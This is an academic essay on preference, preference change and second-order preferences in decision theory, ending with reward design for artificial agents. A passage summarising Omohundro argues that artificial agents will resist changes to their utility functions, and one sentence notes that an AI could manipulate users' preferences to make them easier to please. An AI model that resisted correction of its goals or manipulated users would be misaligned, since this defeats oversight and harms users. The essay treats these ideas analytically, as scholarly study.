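Heroin has the opposite effect. The user wants euphoria, but each experience of it makes the next one harder to produce. Suppose a unit of euphoria takes one dose at first and two doses later. If he responds by cutting back from 10 units of euphoria to 8, he still goes from using 10 doses of heroin to using 16, even though his tastes haven't changed.

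Stigler and Becker admit that no one can prove their hypothesis directly, and they ask readers to judge it by how much it explains. The heroin case is a success by that standard, since "he came to like it more" doesn't explain why the user enjoys it less. But the ranking they hold fixed is over units of appreciation and euphoria, which nobody can observe and which they introduced in order to keep the ranking fixed. If we instead define preferences over the options people actually face, such as hours at concerts and hours at the cinema, the listener's preferences have changed.

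The choice of description matters when they evaluate people's lives. They conclude that a user who correctly foresaw the effects of heroin would be worse off if someone prevented him from taking it. This follows if he has the same preference ranking throughout. If heroin changes what he wants, we would have to compare satisfaction across two rankings, which Broome showed utility functions can't do.

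### One ranking or several?

Sen objected to economists using a single preference ranking to describe a person's choices, her interests, her welfare and her view of what she should do. He wrote that someone who had no use for the differences between these would be "a bit of a fool".

He distinguished two ways of caring about others. If it makes you sick to hear of someone being tortured, you feel sympathy, and your own welfare improves when the torture stops. If you feel no worse but think the torture wrong and are ready to do something about it, you are acting from commitment. Commitment can lead you to choose what you expect to be worse for you, so your choices no longer reveal your welfare.

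Suppose Nadia can spend Saturday resting, visiting her sick uncle or counting votes at a polling station. She might rank these options in at least three ways.

| Basis of the ranking | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own comfort | Rest | Visit | Count votes |
| Her welfare, including sympathy | Visit | Rest | Count votes |
| What she thinks she ought to do | Count votes | Visit | Rest |

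Nadia visits her uncle. An economist who knows all her choices can construct one ranking from them, but that ranking won't show that she wishes she were more public-spirited. Sen proposed representing that wish by ranking the rankings themselves. Nadia might put the public-spirited ranking first, the ranking by her own welfare, which includes her sympathy for others, second, and the ranking by her comfort last. This is a second-order preference, a preference about which preferences to have. She can then regard acting from sympathy as better than acting for comfort, even if she falls short of her ideal.

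A defender of the standard theory can answer that the outcomes already include everything Nadia cares about, so one overall ranking is enough to predict what she does. That seems right, but the defender can then no longer use that ranking to measure her welfare, and that use is most of what Sen was attacking. The theory must also account for her wish to be different. If someone offered her a course that would make her more public-spirited, we could rank taking it among her other options. We would then know whether she would take the course, but not whether her ideal or her present inclination should count for more.

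Sen had made a similar point against Harsanyi, who gave each person an ethical ranking as well as a personal one. According to *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012), Sen complained that this provides no basis for choosing when the two rankings conflict. A ranking of rankings does at least order them, although Nadia may still fail to act on the one she puts first.

### Wanting only what is available

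In the standard model, the agent first ranks the options, and her circumstances then determine which of them she can have. The philosopher Jon Elster argued in *Sour Grapes* (1983) that her circumstances often shape the ranking itself. His title comes from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster called preferences adaptive when they adjust to what is possible without the agent intending or noticing it.

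A girl whose village doesn't allow girls to go to school may say she wouldn't want to go anyway. Her preferences may satisfy every axiom. If we measure her welfare by how far she gets what she prefers, the ban does her no harm, and if we ask what she would pay to have it lifted, she may answer "nothing". Elster asked why anyone should base a theory of justice on satisfying wants that injustice may have produced. In a case like hers, it seems harder to defend taking preferences as given as a way of respecting people's own aims.

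But people often do well to adapt. A dancer who loses a leg may come to care about choreography instead, and we wouldn't tell her to keep longing for the stage. Elster distinguished sour grapes from deliberate attempts to shape one's own desires, such as the Stoics recommended, and from changes that come from experience. The fox in the fable disparages the grapes only because he can't reach them, and he would want them again as soon as he could. Someone who prefers the city after living in both the city and the country will probably still prefer it when she can no longer live there.

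This test is useful, but it can't settle every case. The girl might still reject school after the ban ended because she had been told for years that school was not for her. To decide whether her preference deserves the same weight as anyone else's, we would need to know how she came to have it, and two people with identical preferences can have very different histories.

### When the question shapes the answer

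Sen and Elster assume that there is a preference to be found, even if it conflicts with others or has a bad history. Experiments on preference reversal cast doubt on this. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked people about pairs of bets with nearly equal average payoffs. One pair offered these bets:

- Safer bet: a 97% chance of winning 400 points, otherwise a loss of 100.
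- Long shot: a 31% chance of winning 1,600 points, otherwise a loss of 150.

People first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. Later they saw the bets one at a time and priced each one. Many chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the long shot. Later writers usually give the prizes as $4 and $16.

Suppose someone chooses the safer bet over the long shot, but prices the safer bet at $3.50 and the long shot at $6. If each price is the sum she considers exactly as good as the bet, then she is indifferent between $3.50 and the safer bet, prefers the safer bet to the long shot, and is indifferent between the long shot and $6. By transitivity, she should prefer $3.50 to $6.

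Lichtenstein and Slovic ran three experiments. The last two columns of the table show how often the price contradicted the choice, depending on which bet the person had chosen.

| Experiment | People | Price requested | Reversals after choosing the safer bet | Reversals after choosing the long shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, imaginary bets | 173 | Lowest selling price | 83% | 6% |
| Second, imaginary bets | 66 | Highest buying price | 51% | 27% |
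| Third, real bets | 14 | Lowest selling price | 56% | 11% |

If people had simply been careless, we would expect similar figures in both columns. They weren't indifferent either, since in the first experiment they reported equally strong preferences whether or not they later reversed them. The third experiment was small but careful. Lichtenstein and Slovic had each person make every choice and set every price three times, with a reminder of the earlier answers before the final one. A roulette wheel then generated an offer for each bet. If the offer was at least as high as the person's price, the experimenter bought the bet for the amount of the offer. Otherwise the person played it. People did best to state the lowest price they would really accept, because asking for more could mean missing a good offer and asking for less could mean selling the bet for less than it was worth to them.

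Lichtenstein and Slovic thought that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards, but not far enough. A choice between two bets has no such starting point. In the second experiment, the relative size of the prizes affected only people's prices, and the difference in possible losses affected only their choices.

Economists looked for a flaw in the method used to show preference reversals. Grether and Plott varied the procedure in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, first published in 1979, but according to Collins and James (2015) the effect persisted. The effect was also not limited to students, since Lichtenstein and Slovic found it among customers of a Las Vegas casino in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*.

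Charles Holt in 1986 and Edi Karni and Zvi Safra in 1987 raised a subtler objection. An expected-utility maximiser does best by stating their true price, but the random offer turns the procedure into a compound lottery, so someone who violates independence may do better by stating a different one. The reversals might then be further violations of independence by people whose preferences are transitive. In 1990 Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman used a design that avoided this problem and traced most reversals to people overpricing the long shot.

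Mellers, Chang and colleagues (1992), in *Preferences, Prices, and Ratings in Risky Decision Making*, gave 24 students an incentive to be consistent. The students rated, priced and compared gambles, knowing that they would play for money whichever of two gambles they had ranked higher in each task. They still ranked the gambles differently from task to task. Mellers and colleagues suggest that people multiply probability and prize when they set a price, but add the two when they rate how attractive a gamble is. For example, a safer bet might get 9 points for its probability and 1 for its prize, while a long shot gets 3 and 4. The safer bet scores higher if the points are added (10 to 7), but the long shot scores higher if they are multiplied (12 to 9).

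Practice can weaken the effect. *The preference reversal phenomenon* (Grether and Cox, 1996) tested repetition, feedback and markets as well as incentives, and Collins and James report that reversals became less common. Perhaps people discover what they prefer by trading repeatedly, or they may just learn how to set prices. Both explanations depend on practice, which few people get when choosing a career.

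So people partly construct their preferences when asked about them, though not from nothing. Mellers and colleagues propose that people value the prizes and probabilities the same way in every task and only combine them differently. This is a problem for measuring utility. We found our traveller's utility for Bangkok by varying a gamble until she was indifferent, and we might have found a different number if we had asked her to price each option instead.

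### Where preferences over outcomes come from

Even economists who take preferences as given explain some of them. Hausman's example is the sharp rise in private prison shares when Donald Trump beat Hillary Clinton, who had proposed closing such prisons. Investors' preferences between those shares and others changed because they still wanted high returns and now expected the prisons to stay open. Hausman argues that if economists couldn't derive preferences among options from beliefs about the options' results and preferences among those results, they could explain a choice only by saying that the agent preferred it.

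In games, this derivation has to start from outcomes, and Lehtinen pointed out that no player can choose these alone. Hausman's example is Darcy's first proposal to Elizabeth in *Pride and Prejudice*. Darcy would most like her to accept and least like her to refuse, but only she can decide which happens.

A game theorist therefore needs to know how players come to rank outcomes, and knowing how much money each player gets may not be enough. Suppose one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other can accept or reject the proposal. If she rejects it, both get nothing. She might reject $1 from someone who keeps $9 for himself, yet accept it if a computer had picked the division at random. Her ranking depends on what she thinks the division shows about him, and we can't write down the payoffs until we understand this.

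Dietrich and List proposed a formal account of how preferences depend on reasons in 2013. At any time, only some properties of the options count as reasons for the agent and affect her preferences. Call the set of these properties M, and let M(x) be the subset that option x has. The agent also has a weighing relation, which ranks sets of properties. She prefers x to y exactly when this relation ranks M(x) above M(y).

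For example, suppose a tenant can rent a flat near her office or one with a garden on a quiet street. She gives the short commute 3 points, the garden 2 and quiet 2. At first she doesn't think about noise, so she prefers the flat near the office, 3 to 2. After a week of bad sleep she takes noise into account and prefers the other flat, 4 to 3. Her weights haven't changed, but she is now considering another reason.

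This model rests on two conditions. If two options share all the properties that count for her, she must be indifferent between them. If a new property starts to count but neither option has it, her preference between them must not change. The second condition gives the model some content, since thinking about swimming pools would violate it if that changed how she ranked two flats without pools.

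Like Stigler and Becker, Dietrich and List explain a change in preference by something that stays fixed. But their explanation lets us ask whether the agent is overlooking a reason she ought to consider, whereas she couldn't be wrong to respond to a fall in the price of appreciation. Their explanation also fits preference reversal, if naming a price draws attention to the size of the prize. It doesn't explain why she weighs quiet against a garden as she does, so a follower of Hume could accept the whole model and still treat the weights as given.

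### Can an aim be mistaken?

Wedgwood rejects Hume's starting point. He holds that rational choices maximise expected goodness, so people can be wrong about what is worth wanting. He asks why our preferences should have authority over what we do, but his main argument is that Hume's followers can't identify any state of mind that could serve as preference in their own theory.

If preferences are likings, a reasonable person's preferences don't form a single ranking, because each liking is a response to one aspect of a thing, and these responses conflict. In Wedgwood's example, the prospect of reading John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* from cover to cover might attract you because the book is illuminating and repel you because it is long.

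Preferences might instead be defined by choices, but then they can depend on what else is available. When the woman with two careers can choose only law or music, she is willing to choose either. When she can also choose law with a raise, she rules out law without the raise but is still willing to choose music. If her choices define her preferences, she prefers music to law without the raise only when law with the raise is also available. A utility function, however, assigns each option the same number in both situations.

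The last candidate is a judgement that one option is better than another. Suppose you think there is a 55% chance that A is better than B by 1 unit of goodness, and a 45% chance that B is better by 100. You believe that A is probably better, but you should choose B, because its expected goodness is higher by 0.45 × 100 − 0.55 × 1 = 44.45 units. Expected goodness alone now determines what you should choose, and Wedgwood concludes that we no longer need preference or utility.

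A Humean can answer each part of this. She can define preference by what the woman would choose if law and music were her only options, which removes the effect of the raise. She can also say that we reach an overall preference by weighing our likings against each other. Wedgwood thinks that a state that results from such reasoning must be a choice or a value judgement. But the tenant can decide that quiet matters more to her than a short commute without believing that quiet is objectively better.

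The Humean can also question the goodness that Wedgwood wants us to maximise. Wedgwood concedes that for any ordinary kind of good, someone may reasonably prefer 100 units for certain to an even chance of 201 or nothing, although the gamble has the higher expectation. He therefore needs a special kind of good, which he calls choiceworthiness and identifies by its role in a theory of rational choice. It is hard to see how we could measure an option's choiceworthiness except by asking how a rational person would gamble for it. A Humean could fairly suspect that choiceworthiness is just utility, with an added claim to objectivity that nobody has yet supported.

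But her own view has consequences that many people find hard to accept. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to anything that will happen on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild pain next Wednesday. He knows the agony will hurt as much as it would on any other day, and his preferences are complete and transitive. Parfit thought him plainly irrational, and he would also be irrational under Broome's rule about outcomes if the day of the week gives nobody a reason to prefer one pain to another.

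In 2009 the philosopher Sharon Street defended the man on broadly Humean grounds. She argued that if we imagine his psychology in full, with no false beliefs and no later regret, he seems very strange to us but not mistaken about anything. Most real people who choose a worse pain because of its date would regret the choice when Tuesday came or turn out to believe something false about it, and a Humean can criticise them for either.

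## By what standard could an agent revise its own preferences?

Even a follower of Hume thinks people should revise some of their preferences, such as a wish to drink from a glass that turns out to contain bleach. That preference is derived, because it depends on a belief about what is in the glass and a preference for water over poison. A basic preference doesn't depend on any other preference. When a derived preference changes, we can ask whether the new belief behind it is true, but it is much less clear what could make a change in a basic preference right or wrong.

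### New information or new tastes?

Our walker gives a utility of 10 to being dry without an umbrella, 5 to being dry with one and 0 to being wet. When she thought the probability of rain was 0.6, leaving the umbrella at home had an expected utility of 4, less than the 5 from taking it, so she preferred to take it. She then hears a forecast that lowers her probability to 0.3. Leaving it at home now has an expected utility of 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 10 = 7, so she prefers to leave it. Her utilities haven't changed, so this is a change in a derived preference.

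Suppose instead that she hears no forecast but starts to mind getting wet less, so that its utility rises from 0 to 4. Leaving the umbrella at home is now worth 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 10 = 6.4, and again she prefers to leave it. This time her ranking of the outcomes has changed as well, because she now prefers an even chance of getting wet or being dry without an umbrella to being dry with one.

Information can cause a change of this second kind too. After reading about a plane crash, someone may come to dread flying even though her estimate of the risk hasn't changed. Reading about the crash caused her new preference without giving her a reason for it.

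According to Dietrich and List (2011), standard models of rational choice allow no genuine preference change, because a rational agent's fundamental preferences are fixed. Bradley (2008), in *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, asks how much behaviour such models can explain. He compares three:

- In classical conditioning, the agent learns something for certain and adopts the degrees of belief that she already had conditional on it. The walker already thought that rain would have a probability of 0.3 if the forecast was good.
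- In Jeffrey conditioning, named after Richard Jeffrey, her beliefs can shift without her learning anything for certain. Suppose she thinks rain has a probability of 0.9 if the clouds are dark and 0.1 if they aren't. A glance through a dirty window lowers her probability for dark clouds from 0.625 to 0.25, which lowers her probability for rain from 0.6 to 0.3.
- In generalised conditioning, her basic desires can change too.

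The last model also specifies how a change in one desire affects others. If getting wet becomes 4 units better for her, and she always thought it 1 unit worse to get wet in her good shoes than to get wet in general, the value of getting wet in those shoes rises from −1 to 3. The general rule is

new value of (A and B) = new value of A + [old value of (A and B) − old value of A].

Someone who holds that tastes are fixed can model her change of taste as a change of belief by splitting "wet" into two outcomes, "wet and miserable" with a utility of −1 and "wet and refreshed" with a utility of 9. If she at first thinks she has a 10% chance of feeling refreshed, getting wet is worth 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 9 = 0. If she later thinks the chance is 50%, it is worth 4. Her choices about umbrellas would be the same on either account.

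But changes in preference that people foresee are difficult to imitate with learning. Someone who expects to learn from evidence can't also expect it to shift her beliefs in a particular direction. If the walker were sure that by spring she would put the chance of feeling refreshed at 50%, she should put it at 50% now. Derek Parfit gave an example of a foreseen change in what someone wants. He imagined a young Russian nobleman in the nineteenth century who will inherit large estates in several years. The nobleman wants to give the land to the peasants, but he expects that by then he will want to keep it. If he thought he was going to discover a good reason to keep it, he would already have some doubts about giving it away. He has no such doubts because he expects to lose his ideals without learning anything.

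Defenders of fixed tastes could add still more outcomes and beliefs to cover such cases, but the agent would need attitudes toward many things she may never have thought about. It may be simpler to say that her tastes changed.

Bradley (2007), in *The kinematics of belief and desire*, treats a change of preference as a matter of judgement and of making up one's mind, which seems true to how people experience it. His equations, though, apply only after an agent has made up her mind about something. They show how she should adjust her other attitudes to fit the change, but not whether she was right to make it.

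The same is true of a model by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, which *Preference change and conservatism* (Grüne-Yanoff 2011) compares with Bradley's. Hansson's agent adjusts to a new preference by changing as few of the old ones as possible. Suppose our traveller, who ranked Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam, comes to prefer Amsterdam to Cardiff. She can move Amsterdam to the top or Cardiff to the bottom, and either way she reverses two of her three comparisons. Reversing the whole order would change all three, so Hansson's rule excludes it. To break the tie, he lets some options be more open to revision than others. If she changed her mind because of a visit to Amsterdam, she should move Amsterdam and keep Cardiff above Bangkok.

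Grüne-Yanoff considers Bradley's model unrealistic and thinks it neglects an important way preferences change. He has also defended caution about revising preferences, arguing that people put effort into forming them and need stable ones to plan. These are good reasons not to change more than necessary, but they favour whatever the agent happened to want before.

### Preferences about preferences

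Perhaps an agent can judge a new preference by asking whether she would prefer to have it. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt compared two drug addicts with equally strong cravings. One hates his addiction and wants to act on his desire to stay clean. When he takes the drug, he acts on a desire he doesn't identify with. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. Frankfurt thought that only someone who cares about this is fully a person.

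Jeffrey showed in *Preference among Preferences* (1974) that ordinary decision theory has room for such attitudes. He later reprinted the paper in the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983). Since agents in his theory rank propositions, they can rank "I prefer smoking to abstaining" like any other, and no special theory is needed. Suppose a smoker assigns these values to her possible evenings:

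| Evening | Value |
|---|---|
| She craves a cigarette and smokes | 4 |
| She craves a cigarette and abstains | 3 |
| She has no craving and abstains | 10 |

She is practically certain that she will have the craving, so she prefers smoking to abstaining. She would also rather not have this preference, because the evening without a craving is the best of the three. These attitudes are consistent and can guide what she does. If a treatment would remove the craving but lower her utility by 2 units, she should take it, because 10 − 2 = 8 is more than the 4 she gets from smoking. But if there is no treatment, her second-order preference gives her no extra reason to abstain tonight, because the table already includes everything she cares about, with smoking at 4 and abstaining at 3.

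An economic model in *Preference over preferences* defines preferring a preference as preferring to behave as if one had it. This makes second-order preferences easier to observe, but it doesn't describe our smoker very well, because she wants to lose the craving. If she abstained by willpower, she would behave as if she preferred abstaining, but she would have the worst evening in the table.

Frankfurt gave second-order attitudes more authority than Jeffrey's theory does. Gary Watson objected in 1975 that these attitudes are just more desires, so adding them to a conflict only increases the number of competing desires. Second-order attitudes can also be the ones that need revising. A. C. W. Bethel gave the example of someone who wants a Porsche and wishes he didn't. He might decide that the wish is spoiling his fun and that he should get rid of it rather than his desire for the car.

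If a second-order preference can be mistaken, we seem to need a third-order preference to judge it, and then a fourth. We could reasonably stop at the second level if second-order preferences were more stable or better informed than the preferences they judge. This is true of many smokers who wish they didn't want to smoke. But if someone wants to lose her tastes because she has absorbed other people's contempt for them, the tastes may be more stable or better informed than her wish to lose them.

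### Why an agent usually keeps its utility function

The smoker accepts a change in her preferences because, by her present values, it makes her evening better. Most changes don't pass this test. Suppose an agent values x at 10 and y at 4, and will choose between them tomorrow. Tonight it can replace its utility function with one that ranks y above x. It will choose x if it keeps its present function and y if it changes, so by its present values changing looks like a loss of 6.

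The new function might assign y a value of 12, but this can't be compared with the 10 because it comes from a different ranking. Concluding that the agent would gain 2 by changing is the mistake that Broome found in Yaari's work on addiction.

Parfit's Russian reasons as we would expect from the argument. He signs a document that will automatically give away the land and that only his wife can revoke. He then makes her promise never to do so, even if he later begs her to.

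The AI researcher Steve Omohundro applied the argument to artificial agents in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He imagined an arsonist altering a book-loving system's utility function so that it enjoyed burning books. By the system's present utility function, this would be a disaster, because its future self would destroy what it now wants to protect. Omohundro concluded that artificial agents will usually try to keep anyone from altering their utility functions.

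He also described exceptions. A system might have preferences about its own utility function. In his deliberately perverse example, a system's utility is the length of time for which its utility function has been the constant zero, so it must give up its present function to get any utility. A system very short of memory might delete parts of its function that apply to situations it is unlikely to meet. And a system might make its threats more credible by adding a taste for revenge and letting opponents see it.

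In each case, the agent still decides by its present utility function. The argument assumes that this function matters only through the choices it leads to, and the exceptions arise when it has other effects. Without this assumption, the claim that agents protect their utility functions doesn't follow from the expected-utility axioms, which allow an agent to care about anything, including what kind of agent it becomes.

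### When other people reward the change

Suppose that others will give the earlier agent, which values x at 10 and y at 4, something worth 7 if they see that it is disposed to choose y. It gets 4 + 7 = 11 if it changes its preference and 10 if it doesn't. By its present standard, it should now become an agent that prefers y.

For this to work, the others must be good at telling a real change from a fake one. Let d be the probability that they reward an agent that has changed, and e the probability that they mistakenly reward one that hasn't. Changing is worth 4 + 7d and staying the same is worth 10 + 7e, so changing is better only if d − e is greater than 6/7, or about 0.86. If they reward agents that have changed 95% of the time and agents that haven't 20% of the time, the difference is only 0.75, and the agent does better by keeping its preferences and hoping to fool them.

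David Gauthier built a theory of morality on a similar idea in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). In Adam and Eve's Prisoner's Dilemma, two Doves get 3 each, two Hawks get 2 each, and a Hawk who meets a Dove gets 4 while the Dove gets 1. Gauthier compares exploiters, who always do what is best for them given what the other player does, with cooperators, who are disposed to play Dove when they expect the other player to do the same. If players can see each other's dispositions, cooperators get 3 when they meet each other and exploiters never get more than 2, so a self-interested person would choose to be a cooperator.

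Gauthier thought people's dispositions were "translucent", meaning that others can identify them more reliably than by guessing, but not perfectly. Suppose half the population are cooperators, and two cooperators recognise each other 90% of the time and both play Hawk the rest of the time. Whether cooperators do better than exploiters then depends on how often they mistake exploiters for fellow cooperators.

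| Rate of mistakes about exploiters | Cooperator's average payoff | Exploiter's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.35 | 2.20 |
| 40% | 2.25 | 2.40 |

At the lower rate, for instance, a cooperator averages 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9 against other cooperators and 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 1.8 against exploiters, or 2.35 overall. At the higher rate, exploiters do better, so a self-interested person has no reason to become a cooperator.

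Even when cooperators do better, they have to play Dove when the time comes. Gauthier held that if it is rational to adopt a disposition, it is also rational to act on it. His critics deny this. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit imagined that a robber threatens your children to make you open a safe. You take a drug that makes you temporarily irrational, so his threats no longer affect you. It was rational to take the drug, even though what you do under its influence is irrational. Gregory Kavka had made a similar point about nuclear deterrence in 1978. A nation might have good reason to intend to retaliate, because the intention could prevent an attack, but no reason to retaliate if an attack came anyway. Gauthier at first accepted that a rational nation would retaliate. By 1994 he no longer thought it rational to carry out a threat that had failed, but he still thought it rational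 to keep an assurance that had left the agent better off.

The criticism has less force if the agent changes its preferences as well as its disposition. An agent that comes to prefer y follows its preferences when it chooses y, so it doesn't need anything like McClennen's resolute choice. Gauthier's cooperators, by contrast, keep their original preferences and pass up a payoff of 4. If they came to prefer mutual cooperation to exploiting a partner, they would have no trouble cooperating, but the table would no longer describe their payoffs and the game would no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma.

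An agent that will change its preferences for a reward may also change them under threat. Suppose someone offers our agent no reward but will impose a loss of 7 unless it comes to prefer y. Keeping its preferences is now worth 10 − 7 = 3 and changing is worth 4, so it changes. It ends up 6 units worse off than if nobody had threatened it, and the threat was worthwhile because the agent was willing to give in. If others can see its dispositions, it might do better to make itself unable to respond to such threats before anyone makes one. This can also be the best choice by its present utility function, but only if the agent foresees the threat.

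### Choosing before you know what you will want

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argued that we can't make some choices by consulting our present preferences. Her first example is the chance to become a vampire. Your friends have all done it and say they love it, but they also say you can't understand what it is like until you try. Paul thinks having a first child is similar, because you learn what it is like to be a parent only by becoming one, and doing so may change what you care about most.

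Paul thinks that when we make such a choice for ourselves, we ordinarily decide how much we would value an outcome by imagining living through it. If we can't imagine being a parent, we can't give parenthood a utility, so we can't compare its expected utility with that of staying childless. She recommends asking instead whether we want to find out what the new life is like. We can value this discovery for its own sake without knowing how the life will feel.

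Many philosophers think that Paul gave up on ordinary decision theory too early. Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa (2015) point out that we can learn from other people how good an experience is without learning what it is like. For example, Geißler and Laude reported in 2016 that about a fifth of parents regretted having children. Richard Pettigrew proposed treating uncertainty about utility like any other uncertainty. If 40% of parents like you give parenthood a value of 2 and the rest give it 8, its expected utility for you is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 8 = 5.6. Paul replies that statistics about other people are too coarse to show how you will respond, and that a person who decides by statistics isn't choosing authentically.

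Kevin Reuter and Michael Messerli (2018) suggest that we often don't need the missing utility. Suppose a couple divide 100 points among everything that matters to them and give 30 to what parenthood will feel like. If their other reasons favour having a child by 55 points to 15, the unknown 30 can't reverse the result. When Reuter and Messerli asked people how they weighed such reasons, most gave the unknown experience too little weight to decide the matter. Vladimir Chituc, Paul and Molly Crockett replied in 2021 that people may neglect the experience only because it is hard to evaluate.

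Paul's proposal does not remove the need for a standard. Your wish to discover a new life is one of your present preferences, and the new life may change it. Someone who cares less about discovery after becoming a parent might think it was a foolish reason to have a child. The proposal also offers little protection against manipulation. Joining a cult would reveal a new way of living too, and the cult's members would recommend it as warmly as the vampires recommend theirs. Their testimony shows that they are pleased with the change, but the change itself may be the only reason they are pleased.

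### Giving future selves a vote

In 2006, Edna Ullmann-Margalit described a man who hesitated to have children because his friends had become boring when they had theirs. He eventually had a child, became boring in the same way, and was happy, though his earlier self would have been dismayed.

Someone who evaluates everything by present preferences would say that he should have refused, unless he already cared about whether his future self would be happy. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Pettigrew instead treats a person's past, present and future selves as a group whose members may disagree, and averages their utilities. For an outcome o, the formula is

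U(o) = w₁U₁(o) + w₂U₂(o) + … + wₙUₙ(o),

where Uᵢ is the utility function of self i, wᵢ is the weight given to that self, and the weights add up to 1. If the outcome is uncertain, the person then takes the expected value of U in the usual way.

Suppose the hesitant man has the utilities below. In each column, his future self is the person he would become if he chose that option.

| Self | Having a child | Staying childless |
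|---|---|---|
| Past | 6 | 4 |
| Present | 3 | 7 |
| Future | 9 | 7 |

If he gives his past, present and future selves weights of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, having a child is worth 0.6 + 1.8 + 2.7 = 5.1, and staying childless is worth 0.4 + 4.2 + 2.1 = 6.7. If he swaps the weights of his present and future selves, having a child is worth 6.9 and staying childless is still worth 6.7, so he should have the child.

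So his decision depends on the weights. Pettigrew gives more weight to selves that are more closely connected to the present one by memories and beliefs, and to those that share more of its values. A past self may also deserve some weight for sacrifices that benefit the present self. But Pettigrew thinks that rationality puts few strict limits on the weights, and some of his reasons for choosing them are closer to moral reasons.

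The average also requires a common scale. Yoaav Isaacs objected in 2020 that ordinary utilities don't provide one for a person's different selves, just as they don't for different people. Doubling the utility function of the man's future self as a parent wouldn't change that self's preferences. But if the weights stayed the same, the value of having a child would rise from 5.1 to 7.8, and the man would have to change his mind. Pettigrew's proposal therefore needs a way of comparing utilities between selves that the expected-utility axioms don't supply.

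It is also unclear who should set the weights. If the present self sets them, it still controls the standard. If every self has a say, we need further weights to combine their opinions about the weights, which starts a regress that looks much like the one for second-order preferences. We can stop the regress by insisting that some weights are reasonable whatever anyone thinks of them, but then we need an argument for those weights.

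Manipulation is a problem whenever a future self has much influence. Suppose a drug would make the man adore counting blades of grass, and his future self would give this life a value of 50. Even with a weight of 0.3, that self would contribute 15 to the total. The total would then exceed the 6.7 for staying childless unless his other selves gave the grass-counting life a value well below zero. An AI system that influenced its users' preferences could benefit from such a rule by making them easier to please. Pettigrew can reply that a self with such alien values should get very little weight. This would limit the drugged self's influence, but also that of the happy father, whose values had seemed alien too. To treat the two cases differently, we would have to look at how each change came about, and perhaps at whether caring for a child gives someone reasons that a drug doesn't.

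The economists' version leaves even more to the individual. *A Theory of Chosen Preferences* (Bernheim, Braghieri et al., 2021) proposes that people adopt worldviews that shape how they judge their experiences. They evaluate a future outcome from both their current worldview and the one they expect to have, and a trait called "mindset flexibility" determines how much weight each gets.

We can illustrate this with a simplified version of our earlier choice. Suppose the agent now values x at 10 and y at 4, but could adopt a worldview that led it to choose y and to value it at 14. If it gives the anticipated worldview a weight of λ and its current one the rest, changing is worth

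(1 − λ) × 4 + λ × 14 = 4 + 10λ.

An agent with no flexibility has a λ of 0 and sees the same loss of 6 as before. If λ is greater than 0.6, changing is worth more than 10 and the agent adopts the new worldview. (This again assumes that we can compare values across worldviews.)

The theory avoids a regress by treating flexibility as a trait that people have, which needs no further preference to justify it. That is reasonable in a theory meant to explain behaviour. If we used it to advise people, though, someone could ask whether she ought to be more or less flexible, and the theory would provide no standard for deciding except the flexibility she already has.

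Very flexible people would also be easy to manipulate. The girl whose village doesn't let girls go to school could, if she is flexible enough, adopt a worldview in which school has no value. By the theory's measure she does well to adopt it, since she can't go anyway. The people who imposed the ban could make her more content by teaching her that worldview.

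## What do the axioms do for the design of artificial agents?

A theorist who studies people describes preferences they already have, but the designer of an artificial agent has to choose a goal for it and then train it to pursue that goal. Designers usually express the goal as a number to maximise, and the expected-utility axioms help to show which goals can be expressed this way.

### Can one number express any goal?

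In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and receives a number, called a reward, after each one. A training algorithm adjusts the system so that it collects more reward over time. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that we can think of every goal as maximising the expected sum of such rewards. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out the conditions a goal must meet for his hypothesis to hold.

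We can treat a goal as a preference relation over lotteries whose outcomes are histories, where a history is the sequence of everything the agent observes and does. If the preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, every history has a utility, and we can define the reward for a step as the amount by which it raises the utility of the history so far. These rewards add up to the total gain in utility over the history, but they may be useless in practice. The reward for one step can depend on everything that came before it, so calculating it could require remembering the whole history. Designers prefer a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step.

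For that, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference. Suppose the agent compares two futures, A and B, and we put the same step t in front of both. The axiom requires the step to multiply the difference in value between the futures by a number γ(t) from 0 to 1, which must be the same for every pair of futures. If A has utility 10, B has utility 4 and γ(t) is 0.9, then A after t must be better than B after t by 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if some reward function r and discount γ give the utilities of histories by the rule

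u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

The new axiom excludes some ordinary goals. Suppose a security robot makes two rounds and should check a different door on each. Which door is better to check second depends on which it checked first. But γ can't be negative, so no step can reverse the order of the futures that follow it. The designer can avoid this problem by adding the last door checked to what the robot observes. "Front door after back door" is then a different step from "front door after front door", much as redescribing an outcome can remove an apparent violation of independence.

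Goals that include a limit on an average can violate the independence axiom. For example, a taxi company might want to maximize its average fare while using an average of at most 10 units of energy per trip.

| Trip | Fare | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| North | 5 | 8 |
| South | 9 | 12 |
| Airport | 3 | 4 |

The company prefers north to south because south exceeds the limit. But an even mixture of south and airport uses 8 units on average and earns 6, while an even mixture of north and airport uses 6 units and earns 4. Both mixtures stay within the limit, so the company prefers the one that contains south.

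A reward function also ranks every pair of histories, as completeness requires. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) point out that it therefore can't express a goal in which two values, such as happiness and justice, are incomparable. They don't recommend abandoning rewards, but they want designers to know what using them rules out.

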